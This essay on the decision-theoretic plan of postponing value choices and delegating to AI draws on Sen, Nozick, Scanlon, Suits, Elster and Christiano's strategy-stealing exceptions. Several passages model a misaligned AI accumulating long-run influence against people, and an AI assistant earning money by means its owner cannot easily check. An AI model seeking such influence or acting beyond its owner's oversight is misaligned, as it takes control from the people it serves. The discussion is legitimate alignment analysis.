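### Ranking an outcome and postponing it

Suppose Ruth's brother is getting married on 12 June and has asked her to give a speech. She could instead work that weekend for good pay, and a friend would give an equally entertaining speech in her place. She thinks it equally likely that, on reflection, speaking at the wedding herself would matter a great deal to her or that she would care only about whether the guests enjoyed the speech. In the first case, giving the speech is worth 60 to her. In the second, it is worth nothing extra, because the friend would do just as well. The weekend's pay will be worth 20 once she has invested it and made up her mind.

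Under the decide-later plan, she would take the job and work out her feelings about weddings afterwards. The table compares the value of her options, including the option she would have if the speech were a storable good.

| What Ruth does | If giving the speech matters to her | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks in June | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Works in June and can still give the same speech later | 80 | 20 | 50 |
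| Works in June and never gives a speech | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Works in June and, if it matters to her, speaks at an anniversary party instead (worth 15) | 35 | 20 | 27.5 |

Ruth cannot work through the wedding and also speak at it, and no amount of money will let her speak at it afterwards. This rules out the second row, which would otherwise make waiting the best choice. Of her remaining options, speaking in June is the best, with an average of 30. Taking the job and later speaking at an anniversary party comes close. It would be the better choice if she valued the anniversary speech at more than 20, since half of that plus her pay would then exceed 30.

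Ruth's values are consistent throughout. She can rank "I speak at the wedding on 12 June" first for the rest of her life, but by July she can no longer choose it. A person's ranking of the outcomes she prefers can include ones she has permanently missed.

A good is not time-bound just because its description includes a date. The two towns drawing lots for a painting could describe a draw this year and a draw in ten years as different comprehensive outcomes and still value the fairness of each equally. If Ruth valued an anniversary speech at 60 just as much, her good would be storable and she should take the job.

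A supporter of the rewriting could fairly say that Ruth should calculate with full outcomes, notice that the speech has a deadline and go to the wedding. That is good advice, but following it means acting, and giving up resources, before she has decided what she values. An AI system that followed Christiano's suggestion and left its questions for later would still have to ask Ruth about the wedding before June.

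### Choosing before the judgement is complete

Sen's other reason for paying attention to the act of choosing is that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging the options. He calls this "decisional inescapability". Ruth is in this position because her brother set the date without waiting for her to make up her mind.

Sen illustrates this with the story of Buridan's ass, which stood between two haystacks, could not decide between them and starved. On the usual reading, the ass thought the haystacks equally good, in which case it could have eaten either without loss. Sen is more interested in the possibility that it could not rank them at all. Even then, it had good reason to eat one of them, because starving was worse than eating either.

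Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal option, to which no alternative is better. If the ass cannot compare the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal. Qizilbash explains that if a theory requires an optimal choice, every available act may count as wrong in such a case, whereas a theory that requires only a maximal choice still gives guidance. Brown defends the weaker standard with the example of a tourist whose guide has promised her one of the most impressive sights in Britain. If the guide shows her Salisbury Cathedral, and nobody can say whether Stonehenge is more or less impressive, she has no grounds for complaint.

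This means that anyone considering the decide-later plan has to compare waiting with the other options. Even if Ruth cannot rank the speech against the job, she can see that staying at home to think about it would be worse than either. Waiting is also less useful if the difficulty comes from the options themselves rather than from her limited knowledge of them. The woman with 100 units and two possible goals gained from waiting because she eventually learned which goal was right. If two goals are not comparable, twenty years of thought will not produce an answer, and the growth of her savings would be the only reason to wait.

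Sen's point also helps a defender of deciding later, because a person can choose a maximal option without judging it to be best. Ruth can give the speech in June and remain unsure for years about how much family occasions matter to her, so she need not settle her values early just because one choice has a deadline. She can postpone her judgement, but only some of the actions that depend on it. The same is true of a society. If it spent fifty years debating how best to bring up children, it would have brought up two generations of them by some method in the meantime.

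## The view that some ends consist in doing or choosing for oneself

Moving the wedding would have solved only part of Ruth's problem. If what matters to her is giving the speech herself, nobody can do that for her, whatever the date.

Many ends consist in doing something oneself. One man wants to play a Bach suite on the cello, another wants to work out for himself whether he believes in God, and two sisters want to build a boat. They could buy a recording, a summary of the best arguments and a boat, but they still would not have done what they wanted to do. As with the couple's wish to raise their own children, no trustee could do it for them. The obstacle is logical, so a more capable AI could not get around it either.

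Some ends that consist in doing something oneself can be postponed. A man who wants to play the cello can start at sixty, and his savings will pay for an instrument, lessons and free afternoons. But even after thirty years of following the decide-later plan, he could buy only the means to play, and would still have to do the playing himself.

### Nozick's three machines

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) gives the best-known argument that people want to do things, and not only to have them happen. He imagines three devices, each supplying something the previous one lacked.

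Nozick's experience machine gives its user any experience she likes. She floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose the next two years' experiences from a large library. Nobody outside needs her, because everyone else can plug in too. Nozick still thinks she should refuse, for three reasons. She wants to write the novel, not just feel as if she were writing it. She also wants to be a certain sort of person, and he says there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. Finally, she would be in touch only with a world that people had made up.

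The transformation machine addresses the worry about character by turning its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be, provided she remains herself. Nozick is sure that nobody would use it to become brave and witty and then climb into the tank, so something must matter besides feelings and character. Perhaps people want to make a difference to the world. The result machine therefore produces any result that its user would have produced and adds her contribution to any joint activity, so the novel now exists and real readers enjoy it.

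By this stage the machines can give the user the feelings, the character and the effects. Nozick is most disturbed by "their living of our lives for us." He suggests that we may want to live, as an active verb, in contact with reality. In 1989 he added that we also want our own free choosing to be real.

The couple's trustee was offering something like a result machine for family life. Such a machine is the purest form of the test that keeps the result the same and changes who did the work, though Nozick gives it only one sentence and says only "perhaps" about what it reveals. Most people would happily use one for the washing-up. It also matters whether other people need the result. A medical researcher who left the machine off so that she could find a cure herself would be putting her own role in the discovery ahead of her patients' lives. So the case for doing things oneself is strongest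 when the result matters little to anyone else, as with the cello, or when other people want her in particular to do it, as Ruth's brother does.

### What people choose when researchers ask them

Nozick assumed that most readers would refuse the experience machine. Philosophers have since asked people, and the answers vary greatly with the wording. Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students, and 84% preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*).

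Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question by telling students that they had been living in a machine all along and asking whether they wanted to leave. If they valued reality for its own sake, they should have wanted to leave. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 87% preferred to stay if their real life was in a maximum security prison, and half preferred to stay even if they were really millionaires in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people tend to favour the state they think they are already in, which psychologists call status quo bias. He argued this again in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

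Weijers tried to remove this bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all of his best experiences there. Rowland then asked about a version of the case in which Boris would be equally happy either way.

| Choice | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 students | 16% |
| Stay in a machine or wake up in prison | 24 students | 87% |
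| Stay in a machine or wake up rich in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| For Boris, if the machine is much more enjoyable | About 80 students | 55% |
| For Boris, if both lives are equally happy | 81 online workers | 10% |

The last two rows fit together if people care about both pleasure and reality, and will give up reality for enough pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* considers it a severe flaw that Rowland gave no option for saying that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality for Boris said it made no difference.

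The status quo objection is therefore partly right. In slides from a 2018 talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers breaks down the shift of about 40 percentage points between Nozick's scenario and the one about Boris. Giving Boris a divided past accounts for 12 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself for another 12, and removing various distractions for 16. In a new survey, 42% of 140 people said that they should accept a place in a machine, compared with 68% of another 101 people who were told that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. Many people who choose reality may therefore do so mainly to be with their family and friends.

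None of these surveys offered anyone the result machine, so they provide little direct evidence about doing things for oneself. The closest evidence comes from an incidental change in the wording of the Boris scenario. An earlier version stated that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 75 of 124 students (60%) chose it for him. The later version stated that they only felt as if they did, and 55% chose it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it gives no sign that real choosing mattered much to the students. A study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven points the other way. According to the encyclopedia, only 29% of their participants would enter a machine, but 53% would take a pill with similar effects on how they felt. This may be because someone who takes the pill still goes to work and brings up her own children, but avoiding the tank and the electrodes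 may explain the difference just as well.

Later work by economists supports the broader claim that feelings are not all that matters. Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* describes an experiment in which people chose on behalf of someone whose beliefs might differ from the truth. Of these people, 42% treated that person's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22% treated it as depending only on his beliefs, and 29% treated it as depending on both his beliefs and the truth. This is evidence that people value facts they may never learn, but it doesn't show whether they also care who brought those facts about. Experiments in which people pay to keep a decision for themselves come closer to answering that question.

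### When someone else would choose better

Choosing is the kind of doing that a good adviser most obviously threatens. In *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986) gives three reasons why people want what happens to them to depend on their own choices.

One reason to value having a choice is that choosing tends to get good results. A diner who orders from a menu usually enjoys her meal more than one the waiter picked for her, because she knows what she feels like eating. Another reason is that a choice can express the person who makes it. A husband wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, so that it shows his feelings for her and his own idea of what she would like. A third reason is that having a choice shows a person's standing. Where adults normally decide whom to marry, a woman whose parents decide for her can reasonably feel that they have treated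 her as incompetent, even if they choose well.

If someone else would choose better, the argument from good results favors letting them choose, so the diner should let a friend order if the friend knows the food and she doesn't. The argument from expression still favors choosing for oneself. Shopping software might find a scarf that the wife would like more, but the scarf would reflect the software's prediction and show very little about her husband. This argument applies only when the point of a choice is to express something, which is rarely true of choosing a boiler.

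Standing survives too, although it requires less of the chooser. Walker (2020), in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that doctors must respect in such cases the patient's equal standing as a competent member of society, and that what matters is having the opportunity to choose. A patient can have that opportunity and still follow her doctor's advice on every point. Likewise, the couple would keep their standing under a trustee they could dismiss at any time, but lose it under one whose mandate was irrevocable for twenty years. Standing also depends on how others live, because if all adults left their medical decisions to the same system, the arrangement would imply nothing about any one patient's competence.

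The opportunity to choose has to be real. Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* begins with someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on a page of terms without reading them. The click is his own choice, but it is unlikely to get him terms he would like, and it expresses nothing about him except that he is in a hurry. An official who signs whatever an AI system recommends is in much the same position.

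In November 2026, AI company leaders disagreed about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some staff at the AI company Anthropic thought humanity should in many cases give authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should stay in charge. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, and Axios stood by its report.

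Under the test's assumption that AI would decide at least as well as people in every case, the argument about cars looks good, because most passengers just want to arrive alive. Amodei's stated objection to AI government also still applies, because he said that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." He holds this process-based value alongside a mostly outcome-based view of tasks such as driving or designing a cancer drug. Wang's remark that people should not accept a "handover" of society is harder to classify, because it could come from someone who expects AI to govern badly or from someone who would object even if it governed perfectly.

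### Goals that people adopt for the sake of the struggle

In games, the result can be worthless without the activity. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." His longer definition has four elements, which golf illustrates. Players have a goal that can be described without mentioning golf, which is to get a ball into a hole. They may use only certain means, such as hitting the ball with a club. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole by hand. Players accept these rules because the rules make the game possible. A caddie could achieve the goal by dropping a ball into each hole, but that would be worthless to a golfer who wanted to play.

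Suits thought that games would matter more as other needs disappeared. He imagines a Utopia in which people can have anything they want by wishing for it. One inhabitant wants to build houses, though houses appear on request, and another wants to do science, though computers already hold all the answers. Suits's main character argues that both would be playing games, like someone who does a crossword without looking up the solution.

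In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two motives for playing games. An achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or for what winning brings. A striving player adopts the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle, reversing the usual order in which people accept the means because they want the end. Suppose two evenly matched friends play chess every Friday, and one finds a book that would let her win every game. She has a good reason to read it if she is an achievement player, but as a striving player she might choose not to.

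Nguyen uses what he calls stupid games to answer the doubt that anyone would try hard to win without caring about winning. In Twister, for example, players twist themselves into awkward positions on a mat, and the best part is when everyone falls over. But the fall is funny only if they were trying to stay up, and someone who falls on purpose ruins it. So people can sincerely pursue a goal during a game even though they took it up for some other reason and will soon forget it.

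Striving play suits the decide-later plan because its goals are easy to adopt and most of them will still be available in thirty years. People still enjoy chess, for example, even though computers have beaten world champions since 1997. Some striving players may have outcome-based values. A pill could replace the game for a man who plays only to relax, if it relaxed him equally well, but not for a woman who wants to find the right move by her own thinking.

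### Elster's objection

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster presents a more serious difficulty. He describes states that are "essentially by-products", which people can reach only while aiming at something else. For example, trying hard to fall asleep keeps people awake, and they cannot become spontaneous by trying to be.

Elster thinks that many benefits of taking part in public life are like this. Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy, admired juries for educating the jurors, whatever they did for the litigants. Elster answers that jury service educates people because they believe they are deciding something that matters. If a judge told jurors that the trial was only for their personal development and that their verdict would have no effect, they would probably learn very little. The benefits are real, but they cannot be the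 main reason for having the institution.

In 1988, Elster made a similar argument about the right to a job, which some people support on the ground that work gives people self-respect. He argued that work does this largely because somebody wants what the worker produces, so a job the state created to give people self-respect would be unlikely to do so.

This bears on activities that people might keep up once AI could get the result without them. Suppose a village's volunteers walk along the river on winter nights to check the water level and warn their neighbours of floods. Over the years they have become close friends, and they are proud of what they do. Then the village installs sensors that never miss a flood. The volunteers could keep walking to preserve their friendship and pride, but it is hard to get up at two in the morning to read a gauge that nobody needs. If Elster is right, the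 benefits will fade because the volunteers are now seeking them directly.

Nguyen's account gives part of an answer. Elster's argument rules out aiming at a by-product directly, but not indirectly. A woman who cannot will herself to sleep can still turn off the light. Similarly, a climber can choose her hobby because climbing absorbs her and then, on the rock, think only about reaching the top. The volunteers could start a walking club and aim to cover every footpath in the county. While they walked, they would want to finish the next path, and friendship would develop without their aiming at it.

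Their pride in having protected the village is different, because people can adopt a goal whenever they like but cannot decide to believe that their neighbours depend on them. Suits seems to have felt this difficulty. At the end of his book, the main character foresees that some people in Utopia will find a life of games hardly worth living. They will persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than the ones that appear on request, and that solved scientific problems need solving again. Someone who wants to be needed in this way cannot safely wait until machines have met every need to decide how much being needed matters to her.

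The objection has much less force when the result includes the person pursuing it. A mother who reads to her daughter at bedtime is trying to comfort her, and the child wants her mother. An AI could read the story more expressively without producing that result. The same is true of an apology or a visit to a friend in hospital. In these cases people can aim wholeheartedly at the result because it still requires them.

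A society could also keep people necessary by leaving some decisions to them. Suppose that human juries reach the wrong verdict in 5% of cases and an AI judge does so in 2%. If the society keeps its juries, the jurors' work is real, because the verdict depends on them, and they will get whatever benefits come from doing it seriously. But out of every thousand trials, 50 will end in the wrong verdict instead of 20. Many of the people harmed by those 30 extra mistakes will be defendants, and nobody could justify the arrangement to them by citing how much the jurors had learned. A better justification would be that defendants have a claim to be judged by their fellow citizens. This argument about standing would be much weaker if most defendants, given the choice, asked for the AI.

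## The view that perishable goods can be bought now from a small budget

Reading to a child or speaking at a brother's wedding doesn't take much time or money. Someone who thinks such things matter could do them now and save the rest of her resources for ends she has not yet chosen. This is a middle position between ignoring time-bound goods and abandoning the decide-later plan because of them. Its supporters agree that nobody can get these goods later, but think that they use up only a small part of what people have.

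### Christiano's eleventh exception

Christiano takes roughly this position in "Other preferences", the last of his eleven exceptions to the strategy-stealing assumption. People care about many things besides the long-run future, whereas an AI that cares only about the long-run future can use all its resources to influence it. If the AI in his example invests all of its 1% of the world's resources and people invest only a tenth of their 99%, people invest 9.9% of the total and the AI invests 1%. The AI's share of long-run influence is then 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%.

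People's share has fallen from 99% to 91%, even though they spent nine-tenths of everything they owned on the present. The price is so low because the AI started with so little. The same calculation with other figures gives the AI these shares of long-run influence:

| AI's share of resources at the start | People spend 10% on the present | People spend 50% | People spend 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2% | 9% |
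| 10% | 11% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% |

With a budget of 10%, people lose less than three percentage points in every row. Spending 90% is tolerable against a weak rival but disastrous against a strong one.

Christiano suggests setting aside people's preferences about the present and considering only those about the long term. He refers to his earlier post *Why might the future be good?*, which contrasts two reasons for optimism. One is that people in the future will want good lives and will bargain to get them. The other is that some of them will be altruists who use their influence to make the world better, which requires that they still have influence.

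Wei Dai calls this step "too glib" in a comment under the essay. If people would wish, after reflection, that they had cared more about the long term, then by their own standards they have lost something by spending on the present, possibly much of the potential value of the universe. People therefore have to set the budget by guessing about their values before they have finished thinking about them. They could also set the budget too low. A man who saves 99% of his income and hardly sees his children may decide at sixty that he should have worked less.

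### Whether the loss happens only once

Christiano expects present spending to give the AI a one-time advantage, and thinks a majority might recover even that, for instance by taxing savers. Whether the advantage is one-time depends on how people set their budget. Suppose they divide their 99 units once, putting 9 into a fund for the present and 90 into a fund for the future. If the future fund grows as fast as the AI's 1 unit, and neither side withdraws anything, the AI will always have 1 unit for every 90 in that fund. People could also make the present fund last indefinitely by spending only its returns.

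Suppose instead that they spend 5% of their whole wealth every year while the AI spends nothing. The AI's wealth relative to theirs then grows by about 5% each year, whatever the rate of return. After 50 years the AI has 12% of their combined wealth, and after 90 years it has half.

*Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016) describes the extreme version of this result, known as Ramsey's conjecture. Under this conjecture, if people differ in how heavily they discount the future, the most patient person ends up owning all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. In some later models, where people realise that their own saving affects the return on capital, everyone keeps some capital.

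Today, wages protect the impatient, since a family that squanders its fortune can go back to work. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that full automation would remove this protection. At present, when the rich accumulate more machines, the return on each machine falls and the workers who operate them earn more. Once machines can run without workers, this stops, and anyone who keeps saving more than others keeps pulling further ahead. A family that splurged would have almost no chance of catching up. The loss in Christiano's example would therefore probably be permanent, even if it happened only once.

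How much a permanent loss matters depends on whether someone needs a certain amount of wealth or a certain share of it. A woman who later decides that she wants a cello and free afternoons needs an amount, and in a fast-growing economy she could have plenty even if her share of the world's wealth fell by 90%. Someone who wants as many galaxies as possible to contain happy people loses in proportion to the fall in her share. Share also matters for scarce goods on Earth. Trammell imagines quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, and a family that wanted that particular beach would have to outbid them.

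The majority might still tax the savers, though Trammell expects this to be difficult because capital can move. Suppose two countries hold equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and investors put all their new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade if returns are 5% a year, and within a year if they are 100%. Investors might also put their machines in international waters or in space, where no country could tax them.

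He also considers requiring people to spend. American law requires charitable foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, and a government could impose a similar minimum on individuals, probably a much higher one if returns were high. If it confiscated any shortfall, the rule would act as a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. In Christiano's example, the rule would force the AI to make some of its paperclips early. But it would also stop people from saving most of their own resources for later, so they would have to exempt themselves or give up much of the plan they were trying to protect.

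### How growth changes the price

The woman with 100 units and two possible goals did well by investing until she knew which goal was right. Suppose she can now take her elderly father back to the village where he was born. The trip costs 10 units, is worth 30 to her, and will be impossible later.

If her savings double while she waits, the 10 units would have become 20. Taking the trip leaves her with 30 + 180 = 210 units of value instead of 200, so she should go. If her savings grow tenfold, the same 10 units would have become 100. Taking the trip then leaves her with 30 + 900 = 930 instead of 1,000, so according to the sum she should stay at home.

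The trip is worth its price only if her savings would grow less than threefold. They take 22 years to triple at 5% a year, six at 20%, and less than two at 100%, though her father and the village are the same in each case. Over a long enough wait, hardly any present good meets this standard. Money invested at 20% for fifty years grows about 9,000-fold, so a birthday dinner would have to be worth about 9,000 times its price. Anyone who followed this rule strictly would put off every pleasure for as long as she could keep investing.

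Faster growth therefore makes present goods harder to justify under the decide-later plan. People can avoid this by setting aside an amount for those goods and not comparing each purchase with what the money could have earned.

The sum that seems to count against a protected share relies on the doubtful assumption that the thousandth unit of later wealth is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that the woman would mind losing a tenth of her later fortune equally whether it was 200 or 1,000. The trip costs her a tenth of it in both cases, so growth is no longer a reason against going.

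Korinek and Lockwood (2026) study a similar choice for a whole society. In their model, an AI owns all the capital and reinvests much of what it produces, and a government taxes the capital to fund people's consumption. They compare the capital to a growing tree and ask how much of it to harvest each year. If equal percentage changes in consumption always matter equally, the best tax rate is 1 − *β*, where *β* is the weight people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's. With *β* = 0.96, the government should take 4% of the capital each year, however fast it grows.

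In a footnote they consider a case they regard as more realistic, in which extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer. With the same *β* and a return of 20%, the best rate rises to about 11%. In this case, faster growth is a reason to spend more now, because people who will be very rich will hardly miss the money.

Growth is a strong argument against the trip only if the value of the woman's later ends keeps rising in proportion to the resources she spends on them. Filling galaxies with happy people might be such an end, unlike learning the cello. Since she doesn't yet know what her ends are, she doesn't know how much she would give up by taking the trip. Keeping a separate fund for the present is a sensible response to that uncertainty, though it doesn't settle how large the fund should be.

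Growth through automation would also reduce the pay people give up by spending time on process-based goods, which is the main cost of many of these goods. Ruth's wedding speech cost her a weekend's pay. If AI eventually does nearly all work more cheaply than people can, as Carlsmith expects, nobody will pay her much to work that weekend, so giving the speech will cost her almost nothing. The same would be true of a bedtime story, which takes little besides a parent's time. This is probably the best argument that a small budget would be enough.

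This view applies less well to the years before full automation. Trammell notes that as long as some goods and services still need human labour, demand for that labour could soar. He also advises anyone who wants a significant share of later wealth to start accumulating capital as early as possible. A couple with a two-year-old might therefore give up the most money by staying at home during the years when their child is small.

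### Scruples about how resources are gained

Wanting to spend money on a trip is different from caring how one earns it. An accountant could record both a trader's trip and her refusal to pay bribes as costs, but the trip reduces the trader's savings once, while the refusal may slow their growth every year.

Suppose honest traders earn 15% a year and those who bribe officials earn 20%. If the honest traders start with 99% of the wealth and everyone reinvests everything, the bribers have 8% of the wealth after 50 years and half after about 108. The honest traders cannot solve this by setting aside a larger fund, because there is nothing they could buy with it.

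Christiano thinks that if people have strong preferences about how they acquire resources, the strategy-stealing assumption probably fails unless a majority restrains the unscrupulous. He does not expect the problem to be large in practice, because most of what people want in the short term seems compatible with gaining resources and defending themselves. He says he isn't confident of this.

The benefits of having scruples can also make up for the losses. Customers come back to a trader who doesn't cheat them, and free societies have done well economically. Carlsmith warns against relying too much on the economic success of free societies, since the evidence covers about a hundred years and people have tried only a few of the possible political systems.

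His talk lists several ways agents with good values might be at a disadvantage. He does not sort them by whether money could make up for them, but they differ greatly in this respect.

| Disadvantage | Example | Could spending make up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral limits on what one may do | A rival is willing to lie and steal | No, unless others enforce the same limits on the rival |
| Harm caused by the most competitive strategy | The strategy involves exploitation or tyranny | No, because adopting it does the harm |
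| Something fragile to protect | Human bodies are vulnerable to disease | Largely, through defences |
| Concern about values changing | A rival does not care what its successors want | Largely, through teaching and checking successors |
| Values that are harder to argue for | A simpler creed wins converts faster | Partly |
| Caution and reflection | A rival acts without considering the harm | Only if people can afford to fall behind for a while |

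A rival may share some of these weaknesses. Carlsmith accepts that if both sides have moral limits, or both have fragile creatures to protect, neither gains an advantage over the other.

Delegating the work to an AI makes scruples harder to uphold. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment that sorts Christiano's exceptions into types, points out that it is easier to build AIs and institutions to pursue goals that are easy to check. The trader can check how much money her AI assistant has made by looking at her bank balance, but she would have to examine thousands of deals to find out whether it made the money honestly.

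If a majority shares her scruples, it can pass a law against bribery. Carlsmith distinguishes such a law from an agreement to end an arms race. Both sides in an arms race would usually prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to agree. A briber who has no objection to bribery gains nothing by giving it up, so the majority has to force him. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a lot of this kind of constraint on competition, but the prospect frightens him. Governments might have to ban the creation of some kinds of minds or limit growth and military power, and the attempt could end in tyranny or stagnation. When an audience member remarks that liberal democracies have long placed targeted limits on capitalism, he replies that the true view is sometimes "kind of boring".

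People can be at a disadvantage simply because they care what happens if they lose. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai gives the example of two companies, A and B, racing to build a powerful technology. A values winning at 3, a win by B at 2 and ruin for both at 0. B values its own win at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can gamble, pass or surrender. The gamble gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both companies. If A passes, B has the same three choices, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

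B would gamble if it got the chance, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 it could expect from passing. A can work this out in advance, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Gambling is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders without having spent anything on the present, and B wins without taking any risk. Taylor's theorem does not protect A, because the total here is not fixed.

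### Goods that no budget can buy

In a reply to Wei Dai, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that if people had fully solved alignment, competition for long-run resources would be close to zero-sum. He grants that keeping up with a rival could require very undesirable steps, such as living in a "biobunker", a shelter against engineered diseases, with little exposure to outside ideas. Someone who did this for thirty years might emerge with a fortune, but if she had wanted to spend those years with her friends, the fortune could not buy the years back. A generous budget for friendship would not have helped either, because she could not have used it inside the bunker.

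Sometimes people have to use up the good itself to compete. In another of Wei Dai's models, two players each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy by burning part of what they own, with each winning a share in proportion to how much they burn. In equilibrium, each player burns half of their holdings, keeps 0.25 of the first galaxy and wins 0.5 of the second, for a total of 0.75. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy instead, each would have had a total of 1. Greenblatt doubts that a real race through space would burn more than a small fraction of the resources, since probes could travel at nearly the maximum speed without using much.

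The model treats the two galaxies as interchangeable, which is reasonable if all anyone wants from them is energy. That assumption would not suit the old forest that an AI's factories might replace. People could protect the forest only by deciding beforehand not to build there, which would leave them with fewer resources for competing.

Setting a budget also assumes that people would give up each present good at some price. Economists have measured such prices in experiments, but some people refuse to name one. A woman who won't sell her vote would refuse a higher offer too. Similarly, a loyal friend doesn't set a yearly limit on loyalty and consider betrayal reasonable once it is reached.

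Giving infinite value to whatever these people refuse to trade is a poor way to fit them into the sum. If the woman gave infinite value to never breaking a promise, even a one-in-a-million chance of breaking one would outweigh every finite good, and she would have to spend all her money on reducing that chance. It makes more sense for her to rule out certain ways of gaining resources from the start and budget with what she can get by other means. She may end up with far less than a rival who was willing to do anything, and still not wish she had acted as the rival did.

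## Which values favour keeping options open

The plan of deciding later suits a value when people can use general resources to buy the thing valued at any time, by any route and from any supplier. Some process-based values meet this description, while some outcome-based values do not, because money cannot buy every end state and some end states are available only briefly. The plan also requires a person who will still be able to choose when the time comes.

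### Five conditions

The conditions come from the case of the woman with 100 units and two possible goals, for whom guessing today was worth 50 and waiting was worth 200. Waiting is worth the full 200 only if she loses nothing she cares about while she gathers the units and can still choose between the goals at the end. Each unit must then achieve as much of her goal as it would have at the start. She must also value a late result as much as an early one, and not mind if somebody else does the work.

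Any one of these can fail while the other four hold. For example, a woman who wants her father to enjoy his ninetieth birthday has no use for a late result, but she may not mind who organises the party or how she got the money.

Resources are useless to a man who wants his sister to forgive him for something he did years ago. Her forgiveness would mean as much to him in ten years as it would now, and he doesn't care what leads her to forgive him. But he can't buy her forgiveness, and offering her money would probably make things worse.

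A woman makes a fortune dealing in looted antiquities and then decides she wants to give her town a museum built with honest money. She has enough money to build a museum, but she can't use it to build the one she wants because of how she made it.

Another woman wants to translate her grandmother's diary herself, even though an AI could produce an excellent translation in a minute.

The person who plans to decide later may also lose the ability to decide. A man in the early stages of dementia wants to leave his savings to whichever charity he would judge best after careful study. The money will be just as useful to the charities in ten years, but by then he will not be able to judge them.

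Partial failures reduce the value of waiting less than one might expect. Suppose a unit of resources will achieve only 70% as much of the first woman's goal later, the late result is worth 80% as much to her, and she has a 90% chance of still being able to choose. Waiting is then worth 200 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 101, which is still twice the value of guessing. But if any of these factors is zero, waiting is worth nothing, however fast her resources grow. Harm done along the way, such as the looting, has to be subtracted from the total separately.

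Only two of the conditions, the ones about the path and about who acts, concern process. A process-based value can meet both, as it does for the two towns that wanted a fair draw for a painting. They care about how one of them gets the painting, but only about what happens after the waiting ends, and any honest official can draw the lots.

### When an AI is better at some ends than others

How well people can turn resources into what they value depends partly on their tools. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is about gaining influence, and leaves open whether an AI would be equally good at using that influence for different goals. In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposes a way to measure this.

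He scores an AI by how lucky a random choice of action would have to be to do as well. If the AI achieves a goal as well as a random pick from the best eighth of the available actions, it has 3 bits of "optimization power" for that goal, because 2³ = 8. If it does as well as a random pick from the best 1,024th, it has 10 bits. The scale allows a fair comparison between easy and hard goals because it measures an action against the other available actions, not against perfect success. Hubinger calls an AI system or training method compatible with strategy-stealing if its score varies little across the goals people might want it to pursue.

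He illustrates the danger of uneven scores with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Suppose Pichai has an AI that sincerely tries to do whatever he asks, but is much better at making money for Google than at leaving the world in a good state. Pichai might give it a lot of influence to increase profits, or have to do so because competitors were using similar systems. His other values would then lose out, even though the AI had never disobeyed him. Goals that are easy to measure would probably be favoured, because current training methods work best for them.

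Someone who saves now and chooses later faces the same problem, since her savings may turn out to serve only the ends that machines are good at. If machines scored equally well on different tasks, the problem would go away for most purposes. It would remain for the woman with the diary, who wants to do the translating herself.

### Kreps's model of flexibility

Economists have a standard account of why people like having options. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps considers someone who chooses a menu now and will pick one item from it later. She likes every menu at least as much as any smaller menu contained in it, and she may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone.

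This would be odd in a person who knew her own tastes. She would value a menu by its best item, so a combined menu would be worth only as much as the better of its two parts. Kreps proves that such preferences are those of someone uncertain about her future tastes, provided that if adding an item to a menu makes no difference to her, adding it to a larger menu makes no difference either.

Ahn and Sarver give the example of a diner who does not yet know whether she will want salad or steak. Suppose she is equally likely to be hungry or to want something light, and would enjoy the dishes as follows.

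| Menu | If she wants something light | If she is hungry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Steak only | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Salad and steak | 8 | 10 | 9 |

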